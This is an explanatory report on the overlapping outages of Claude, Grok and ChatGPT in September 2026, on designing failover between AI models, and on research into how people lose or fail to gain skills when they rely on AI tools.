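Three large AI services failed within about 90 minutes of each other on the morning of 3 September, Eastern time. Walker (2026) wrote during the outages, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Tauschek (2026) later set out the sequence in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

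| Service | First notice | End | What had problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9:26 | 12:16 | Web app, API, Claude Code and the office assistant Cowork |
| Grok (xAI) | 9:30 | Shortly after 13:00 | Web, mobile apps, plugins and the API in two US regions |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 10:43 or 10:58 | 12:55 | 15 ChatGPT components and four Codex components |

Accounts of OpenAI's incident differ on when it began. Tauschek reports that the company opened the incident at 10:43 and applied a first remedy 34 minutes later. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of the status log, records a start at 10:58, with engineers monitoring a fix from 11:50. Both give 12:55 as the end, so the outage lasted about two hours, not 34 minutes. The log classes the incident as "minor", although it lists 19 components.

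Google's Gemini may have been a fourth case. Outside monitors recorded a rise in failed requests between about 10:45 and 11:15, but Google posted no incident.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Anthropic said it had found its fault but did not identify it, and xAI had not given a cause at the time of Tauschek's note. OpenAI has since marked its incident page as having a published write-up, but an account of OpenAI's own fault can't establish what stopped the other two services. Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, showed no broad outage that morning. This makes it less likely that one of them caused all three outages, but a smaller shared part, such as a network carrier or a login service, could still have been responsible.

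Coincidence is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose each of the three services has an incident every four days, about the average Chu and colleagues found for ChatGPT. If incidents began at random times, all three services would start one within the same 90 minutes about once in 15 years. If incidents occurred only during the same 40 working hours each week, this would happen about once a year. Real incidents are less tightly bunched, and most are smaller than these were, so three broad outages must coincide less than once a year. But Rigsby notes in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* that ChatGPT had already had a separate disruption on the Monday of that week.

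Tauschek also raises the possibility that Claude's outage overloaded its rivals, as people and programs switched to them and automatic retries added to the load. The timing fits this better for ChatGPT, whose problems came more than an hour after Claude's, than for Grok, whose first notice came only four minutes later. But the timing is weak evidence, because a company may post a notice well after a fault begins. Only the companies' traffic records could show whether requests moved from one service to another.

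Whatever the explanation, an office with Claude as its main model and ChatGPT as its backup would have had trouble with both from about 10:58 until 12:16. Some requests probably still got through, because the companies reported elevated errors and partial outages, not a complete outage.

### Shared parts that customers cannot see

Earlier failures show that two suppliers can depend on the same part. Tauschek describes a June 2025 case in which Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several services for nearly two and a half hours because one of its storage systems relied on an outside service that failed during the Google incident. A customer who bought from both companies to guard against an outage could still have lost service from both.

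In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's American cloud regions disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. The breakdown lasted more than 14 hours. Chu and colleagues had listed Microsoft's Azure as OpenAI's cloud, so a customer who had checked that listing would not have expected an Amazon fault to affect ChatGPT. The next month Cloudflare sent an oversized file throughout its own network, and nocode.tech lists OpenAI's services among those affected.

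AI services that share a cloud provider do not always fail together. Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's cloud during the period Chu and colleagues studied, and they never had outages on the same day. Chance alone would have produced no more than two or three shared outage days, so this is not strong evidence that their outages were independent. It does suggest that most outages in that period started in the AI companies' own systems rather than in the cloud.

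A contract between an AI supplier and its customer is a poor guide to these connections because it need not name the companies the supplier relies on. The supplier can change those companies, or move work between data centres, without a new agreement from the customer. If availability falls below a promised level, the customer may get a credit on the bill, but the credit doesn't get the interrupted claims processed. Luke Kehoe, the Ookla analyst behind the disruption count, argues that AI has become "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because customers are exposed to both the cloud company's failures and the AI supplier's own.

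Suppliers organise status pages by product, so the pages don't show customers which network has failed. OpenAI's notice on 23 July, for example, listed parts of the API, ChatGPT and Codex. Sometimes an outage also affects the status page itself. Amazon's S3 storage service broke down in 2017, and the tool that Amazon used to update its status page depended on S3.

Suppliers also publish average availability figures. OpenAI notes on its incident page *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) that its figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. OpenAI posted the first notice of that incident at 1:50 and the last at 1:52, but these are the times of the announcements, and the errors may well have started earlier.

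Error messages can mislead customers about who caused a failure. OpenAI (2026) explained that on the night of 2 June 2026 its systems wrongly rejected Codex requests with the error code for too many requests. An engineer who believed the message would have looked for a fault in the customer's own programs.

User reports can reveal a problem before the supplier does, as in April 2024, but they come from people who notice a fault and choose to report it. Errors received by an unattended retrieval agent will not show up on Downdetector. Status pages and user reports both tend to miss a silent loss of quality, such as the one caused by Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025. They also don't measure the work that an outage ruins. Tauschek points out that one failed request from an agent may waste several minutes of work and leave changes half made, whereas a person chatting with a model loses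 a single reply.

Tauschek recommends that organisations monitor AI services themselves by sending regular test requests to the exact models and regions they use. The claims office could send each supplier a dummy claim with a known answer every five minutes and record wrong answers as well as errors. Within a few months, the office would have a fair idea of how often each supplier fails for it.

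Learning how often two suppliers fail together would take far longer. If each is down 0.5% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year, so a year without a joint failure would not prove that they fail independently. Claude's and ChatGPT's outages on 3 September overlapped for 78 minutes, counting from the later starting time, which is as much overlap as we would expect in six years at that rate.

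## Tests of switching from one model to another

A second supplier helps during an outage only if the office can move its work there. This is usually the job of a gateway, a program that routes each request from the agents to a supplier. If the drafting agent's model stops answering in the middle of a claim, the gateway has to detect the failure, limit its retries, stop calling the failed model, choose a substitute, hand over the work so far and check the new model's answers. Later it has to switch back. Each of these steps can introduce a new fault.

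### From the first error to the switch

Error codes and timeouts reveal most failures, but other software can hide them. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied changes to public programs on the code-sharing site GitHub after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the program had replaced the error with something else, such as an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If code like this handles the error before it reaches the failover trigger, the system won't switch to the backup model.

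The health check that detects failures can also cause an outage. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a gateway whose health check blocked all other requests while it waited for a database. Such checks can run every ten seconds, so the gateway stalled repeatedly.

Gateways usually retry before switching, since many errors pass within seconds. Retrying is dangerous when the failed request was an action. If an agent tells the payment system to send £1,200 and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a retry may pay the claimant twice. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference so that the payment system can detect a repeat. The substitute model has to reuse that reference, because the system would treat a request with a new one as a separate payment.

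Retries can also overload a service. In tests for *FailureAtlas*, 100 agents met the same brief error and all retried at the same fixed interval. They exceeded the supplier's limit each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Pandey and Singh recommend waits that grow longer and include a random delay. The version they used in a companion study, *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), was

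wait = the smaller of 30 seconds and 2ᵃ + a random fraction of a second

where a is the number of earlier retries. The waits are therefore about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. Spreading out requests doesn't create headroom, however. *ContinuityBench* ran into trouble with a free version of Google's Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute. At that rate, 100 requests need more than six minutes, but five retries are over in about 35 seconds. The final test used only Anthropic's Claude as the substitute, so its success doesn't show that longer waits would have solved the Gemini problem.

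After repeated failures, a circuit breaker stops the gateway from calling the failed service for a while. Safeguards like this can also block a healthy service. A bug report about LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, describes a counter of requests in progress that went up when each request began but did not always come down when the supplier failed. Eventually the counter reached its limit, and the gateway refused all new requests although none were in progress.

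The substitute needs enough spare capacity and should preferably run on a different network from the failed service. It also has to accept the request. Kim found that some replacement models rejected settings their predecessors had accepted, such as the old way of limiting an answer's length, so changing only the model's name didn't restore service.

### Handing over an unfinished conversation

A hosted model typically has access only to the part of a conversation included in the request. *ContinuityBench* tested what happens when a gateway leaves out the earlier messages. Pandey and Singh wrote 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. The first message contained a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, and the last was a question about it. At that question, the test program simulated a timeout, a server error or a rate limit at OpenAI and sent the request to Claude instead.

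One gateway forwarded the whole conversation and the other only the last message. Over five runs of the 150 conversations, with 100 in progress at a time, Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases (99.2%) when it received the whole conversation and in none when it received only the last message. Forwarding the history barely changed the average response time.

The zero was almost guaranteed, because Claude could not recall a fact it had never received. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company with its own gateway, present the second design as standard industry practice. But they also describe LiteLLM as forwarding the same request to another supplier, and in the format they used, that request contains the whole conversation. The experiment therefore shows that Claude can find a fact in a short conversation. It doesn't measure how many real gateways lose the history, and it doesn't cover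 interrupted tasks such as a half-finished payment, because the conversations involved no tools.

A more informative result came from an accident during development, when an early version kept all the conversation histories in one shared store. It worked almost perfectly with five conversations at once, but with 100, the conversations overwrote one another and the share of facts recalled fell to about 28%. Claude received pieces of other people's conversations, yet every request was still reported as successful. In the claims office, a letter to one claimant could contain another's details. Giving each conversation its own copy of the history fixed the problem.

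In another LiteLLM bug, a model made two tool requests at once and the gateway gave both the same number, so the receiving program joined them into one unreadable instruction. The error appeared only on the next turn, which led developers to look for a network fault.

*ContinuityBench* simulated the supplier failures but used real models to produce the answers. Of the five faults listed in *FailureAtlas*, two, the mixed-up histories and the retry storm, arose unexpectedly in the researchers' own tests, and LiteLLM users reported the other three. The two papers disagree about the details of the retry storm. One describes Gemini's real limit and two-second retries, while the other describes a mock supplier and one-second retries. Pandey and Singh argue that silent faults do the most harm because monitoring misses them. That is plausible, but a catalogue of two silent faults and three obvious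 ones can't show how common either kind is.

### A working substitute can behave differently

Engineers often adjust an agent's instructions until one model follows them well. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested instructions tuned for each of several models on the others. One set improved the performance of all seven other models, but the set that had helped its own model the most made five of the other seven worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that instructions tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of logical inference.

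*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Shortened instructions usually worked on other models, although those from one Qwen model worked on none of the five others tested. An office can therefore expect its instructions to usually work on a substitute model, but it has to test that model to find out whether they do.

Models also differ in how reliably they follow the same rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often models still followed the rules after attempts to pressure them, and found rates from 93.8% to 97.1%. A substitute may refuse a request that the original accepted, for example because the claim describes a violent burglary. If the gateway treats any text as a success, the refusal could be sent in place of the letter.

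A new version from the same supplier can cause similar problems. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 test questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score for following instructions by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 8.3% of the items and reliably better on 11.3%. An office that looked only at the average would miss the losses. The share of losses would probably be smaller for routine claims, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent.

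Their results also show how much formatting can matter. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when the marking ignored small differences in format. A supervisor might not notice such differences, but a program that expects an amount on a particular line could reject the letter. Likewise, if engineers built the output check around the old model's style, it may reject good letters from the substitute.

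### Taking over in mid-conversation, and switching back

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model continues another's conversation. In each of two tests, nine models each wrote the early turns of 200 conversations, and each model then wrote the last turn for every version. The researchers compared the results with those from conversations that the last model had handled from the start.

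On a test of cumulative instructions, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. On questions about a passage of text, the change was at most about four points in either direction. Of the 72 possible switches, 16 had a statistically significant effect on the question results and 18 on the instruction results, while chance alone would produce about four in each test. Some models seemed to stick to earlier answers even though the passage was still in front of them.

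A switch that counts as a gain in this experiment can still leave the customer worse off. GPT-5-nano scored 0.689 on the questions when it handled the whole conversation and 0.731 when it took over from Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini would have scored 0.786 if it had stayed in service. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a substitute before using it. The claims office should compare the substitute's decisions with those the original model made on the same files.

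Switching back can also cause problems, because the main model inherits the substitute's work. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on linked shopping, travel and web-search tasks and changed the model partway through. The new model tended to copy the previous model's habits, such as how it worded searches and whether it checked its work. Stronger models usually did worse after inheriting a weaker model's history, even when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures.

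| Change of model | Tasks completed with full history | With summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B to the weaker Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B back up to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 29.9% |

The researchers tested each change of model separately, but together the results suggest a rule for an outage. When the office moves to a weaker substitute, it should pass on the full history. When it returns to the stronger model, it should summarise the substitute's part. Choi and colleagues tried this rule with repeated switches, and it generally beat the alternatives on shopping and travel tasks. Even with summaries, the stronger model did worse than if it had done all the work itself. The main system's records also need to include everything the substitute did, or the main system may reopen a claim the office has already paid.

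### Three kinds of backup

The least disruptive backup is often the same model on another company's servers, because the instructions should need little change. The match may not be exact, however. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts of open-weight models can differ in their safety filters, speed, input length limits and numerical precision. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five hosts of the same Llama model and found that their outputs differed from those of a reference copy by varying amounts. It interprets this as evidence of different settings, not lower quality. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traced one discrepancy to a missing space at the start of the output, which is harmless in a letter but could cause errors in a program that compares text exactly.

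A different supplier's model needs more testing and will share some of the first model's errors, but it can keep working if the first supplier withdraws its model everywhere.

The office could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. No supplier could then switch it off remotely, but the office would have to keep it working. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported by April 2025. Crashes made up 61.1% of them and wrong or poor output 33.9%. The surrounding software and hardware caused about 45% of the failures, and users' settings or misuse caused another quarter. Incompatible software libraries accounted for 151 cases, and 54 crashes occurred because the graphics processors ran out of memory.

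The office could run into problems like these if it started its backup for the first time during an outage. The causes were similar across all three model families, so keeping both a Llama and a Qwen model on the same server would give little protection against a bad software update. The figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the installations that worked, and some of the failures happened while users were training models further.

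| Backup | Protects against | Doesn't protect against | Test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, another host | The first host's outages | The model's own mistakes, or withdrawal of a closed model everywhere | Formats, filters and length limits |
| Another supplier's model | The first supplier's outages and withdrawals | Shared networks and shared errors | Instructions, refusals, tool use and accuracy |
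| Self-hosted open-weight model | Outages and withdrawals at outside suppliers | The office's own hardware and software faults | A start from cold at full load |

### Whether automatic failover is worth its cost

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) doubts that automatic failover between different models is always worthwhile. Failover adds engineering work, and the office has to keep testing its system with every model it might use. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports a forced model migration roughly every 12 months, so with two suppliers the office might face two a year.

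Switching models during outages could prevent only a few delays, which matter little for work that can wait. Claude was down for 13 hours in the 90 days to early September 2026, or 0.6% of the time. If all of that fell within working hours, it would be about 2.5% of them. The downtime would therefore delay between two and ten of the office's 400 daily claims on average, and the agents could process most of them later. A gateway handles every request, even when nothing is wrong, so one that spoiled 2.5% of requests would cancel the benefit even if all the downtime fell within working hours.

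By contrast, a slightly worse substitute does little harm in a short outage. If it handles ten claims a day and its error rate is five percentage points higher than the main model's, the office gets one extra bad letter every two days. The gateway's own faults and the cost of maintaining it are stronger objections.

The reply is that averages hide the cases people need backups for. A service that directs emergency repairs can't wait three hours, and a withdrawal can last for weeks. However, being able to switch doesn't ensure that anyone prepares. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the old model's shutdown date, though not all of those programs had visibly broken. In the unadjusted data, the share was 70% among programs that already had a layer for switching models and 72% among those without one. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the repair smaller, but the median repair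 added 20 lines of code with a layer and eight without, perhaps because the programs with a layer were already larger. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite.

The claims office would probably get better value from a tested substitute that a supervisor can turn on than from automatic failover for everything. The office could still automate the switch for the retrieval agent, which only reads files. Before a substitute handles any payment, a supervisor should check which payments the first model had already sent.

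## Studies of people who lose or lean on AI tools

To check which payments a failed model has sent, a supervisor needs to know where the record is and what a correct payment looks like. People who hand a task to an AI component may lose some of their ability to make such checks, and can lose it in different ways.

Three supervisors could struggle in different ways when the drafting agent stops. The first can still write a sound letter but needs half an hour, and so has lost only speed. The second can tell a good letter from a bad one but can no longer write one, and so has lost skill. The third fills in an old template quickly but can't say why an exclusion applies to this claimant. This supervisor lacks understanding, and can neither judge the agent's letters nor help repair the agent.

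Extra staff can make up for lost speed, but they can help with lost understanding only if they know the policies themselves. The kind of loss a study measured therefore matters, and most studies measured only one or two kinds.

### Operators of automated plants

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws a similar distinction for operators of automated industrial plants, who need practice to steady the plant by hand and knowledge of how it behaves to work out what went wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner again. The operator is also likely to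 have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and the job needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge thought operators gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice would mostly be wasted. She warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would not have those skills. The claims office is in the same position if its supervisors wrote letters for ten years before the office began using agents.

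Even a fully skilled operator needs time to learn the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. A supervisor who takes over from the coordinator at eleven in the morning doesn't get that time, and has to find out which letters are half finished while new claims arrive.

Bainbridge was just as doubtful about monitoring. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person could and uses more information, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Where people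 have to check the details, she wanted the computer to work by methods and at a pace they could follow, even if this was less efficient.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier studies, with no new measurements. It also describes a plant where operators refused to become dependent on automation. Managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

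In 2014, researchers tested part of the argument by combining 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. At a low degree, the machine only gathers or analyses information, while at a higher degree it also chooses an action or carries it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. The average was 0.51 for routine work, so more automation generally helped while it was running. After the automation broke down and people had to take over, the average was −0.34, so performance was generally worse where there had been more automation.

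The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. If this holds in the claims office, supervisors would have more trouble taking over from the drafting agent, which proposes a decision, than from the retrieval agent.

Only about half of the experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, and some of those found no decline. A rank correlation also shows the direction of an effect but not its size. The breakdowns came during the experiments, after a spell of reliable automation, so people probably performed worse more because they had lost track of the situation than because their skills had faded. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, a view they share with Perrow, and they doubt that anyone can predict from such experiments how people will perform in complex work.

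### Four days without a language model

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to do without language models for four consecutive working days. Six were university students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. All ten kept a diary of the moments when they wanted a model's help, and the researchers interviewed each of them afterwards.

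The most common problem was delay. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without a model, so an office's outage plan may be too optimistic if it relies on staff estimates. The English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took much longer. One student put tasks off until the study was over, and another gave up organising information that a model would normally have sorted for her.

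Some participants also lowered their standards. A graduate student who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that they didn't have to be perfect. A missing checker causes a similar silent loss of quality, but here the loss came from people's own decisions. Several participants disliked asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, though some who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

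Participants said they worked more slowly but understood their work better, because they had to build the reasoning themselves. When they used a model, they had tended to accept its output without working through each step.

The researchers did not time participants' work or assess its quality, so these findings are all self-reports from a few people chosen for their heavy use. The 200 diary entries don't show how often people wanted help, because the researchers asked each person for at least five a day, a minimum that adds up to exactly 200. The study may also have missed the tasks on which people depended most. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

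Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people have rearranged their work around language models, not that their skills have declined. But all ten participants said that using the models had held back their skills. The study never tested what the participants could do without the models, so the diaries can't show whether their skills suffered.

### When the tool fails without warning

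The people in the diary study knew when they would lose their tools and when they would get them back. Researchers at a university in the American Midwest tested an unexpected loss in a preregistered experiment with 71 undergraduates. They randomly assigned the students to work without AI, to work with ChatGPT, or to expect ChatGPT and then learn that an IT problem had cut it off. All the students did timed tasks in verbal reasoning, mathematics and writing.

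In the preliminary results, students with a working ChatGPT did better at mathematics but not at the verbal tasks. Those who had expected ChatGPT and lost it wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected it. The session was too short for the students to lose any skill, and random assignment should have made the groups similar. Not getting the help they expected must therefore have slowed them down, perhaps because they had planned their work around it.

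The researchers then let the students improve their answers using what they called an advanced AI model, which gave wrong answers. Students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the wrong ones. Each group had only about 24 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, supervisors may be least critical of AI output just after an outage, when the office has switched to a substitute model that needs more checking than usual.

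Rowe (2026), a regular user of Claude, describes a related problem during several hours-long outages in March 2026. On reaching a usage limit, Rowe would set the work aside, because it made more sense to wait two hours for a model to do it in five minutes than to spend an hour on it. During the outages, Rowe got the work done with Gemini but didn't know whether to rebuild the context there or wait for Claude to return. This is one person's account, but it suggests that an office could reduce the disruption by telling people early how long it will stay on the substitute, even if the first model comes back sooner.

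### Doctors on the days without AI

Longer exposure could weaken the skill itself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021.

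The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months or so before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months or so after. They left out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

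Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were otherwise alike, about 39 of the 648 examined on those later days had an adenoma that the same doctors would have found before the AI arrived. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated that exposure to AI lowered the odds of finding an adenoma by 31%.

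The doctors appear to have become less skilled, or perhaps less attentive. There is no sign that those with decades of experience had forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less actively when the AI is off.

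However, the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them:

- The later patients were slightly younger, and fewer of them were women. Younger patients have fewer adenomas, but men have more, so these changes push the rate in opposite directions. The researchers adjusted for both.
- Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have a large effect on what they find. It is also unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients had an examination without AI.
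- The doctors were busier. Counting those with AI, the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Tiredness or haste could have lowered the detection rate even if the AI had no effect on skill.

Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone caused the decline in detection rates. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. But a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway, so some of that pattern could be chance.

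The study found no decline in the detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous. Doctors found an average of about 0.06 per examination in both periods, but these adenomas are too rare for the figures to be reassuring. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only this study.

### A follow-up in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The table shows how often they found a growth at least five millimetres across.

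| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. After they lost it, neither group's results differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the six experienced doctors did better than at the start and three did worse, which is about what chance would produce.

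The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Among the less experienced, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They were also about 17 months further into the trial, so growing experience may have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI held steady after its introduction.

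Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any effect may have worn off. Another explanation is that AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, which would have given them little reason to rely on it. The two studies also used different AI products and counted different growths.

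The timing explanation would matter to anyone planning to switch a component off, because it would mean that a short outage could do more damage per day than a permanent removal. The Polish doctors resembled an office whose agent is only sometimes available, whereas the Norwegian doctors had time to readjust to a permanent loss. If the effect does wear off, performance would be worst in the first days after the switch-off, and an average over a hundred examinations could easily hide this.

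Doctors still in training may even benefit from using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

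### Programmers learning something new

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code (a "library") that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

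The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time.

The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI. Members of the AI group understood less afterwards and had saved little time. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

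How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
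| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69%. But the participants chose their own approach, and better or more curious programmers may have been more likely to ask questions. The researchers also defined the groups after watching recordings of the sessions, and some groups were tiny.

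The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when a model writes their code but disputes the finding on speed. Half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand, and without them the AI group was 25% faster. Excluding them could bias the comparison, because they may have been slower workers anyway. Goedecke also notes that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model even then. A better model would probably have saved more time, but it might also have left people with fewer errors to learn from.

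Goedecke also argues that faster workers do more tasks and so may learn more overall. If someone learns 75% as much from each task, doing a third more tasks would make up the difference. That holds only if the extra tasks teach something new, and Goedecke admits not knowing whether this happens in practice.

Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they would remember a month later. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. Programmers with AI scored lower than those without it at every level of experience.

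In an early trial run, about 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second run, with explicit warnings, about 25% still did. If an office switches off its drafting agent, its staff may likewise turn to another model without saying so, and nobody will have tested that model on the office's letters.

### Why other studies disagree

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many similar experiments, most of them with students, and finds mixed results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice results by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam results.

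In a study of 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant for explanations. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

Kumar and colleagues had 968 participants practise responding to people with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts. The participants improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. The claims office could use its checking agent similarly, with supervisors writing some letters themselves and the agent marking them.

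Fan concludes that the effect seems to depend on who does the thinking. The experiments didn't control this directly, only which tool people had, and people can follow hints passively or check a full answer carefully. Fan also distinguishes people using a skill they already have from people still learning one. The Polish doctors belong to the first group and the Trio programmers to the second, so neither study can confirm or refute the other.

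Companies are unlikely to notice either problem from their own records. Fan points out that usage logs record tasks and output but not what people could do unaided. The claims office's screens might show letters per hour rising for years while the supervisors got worse at writing letters themselves.

### Running software that nobody on the staff can explain

Operator dependence is most serious when a team runs a component that none of its members could diagnose or repair. This can happen more easily with AI tools, because a small team can now have a model write a coordinator that the team could not have written.

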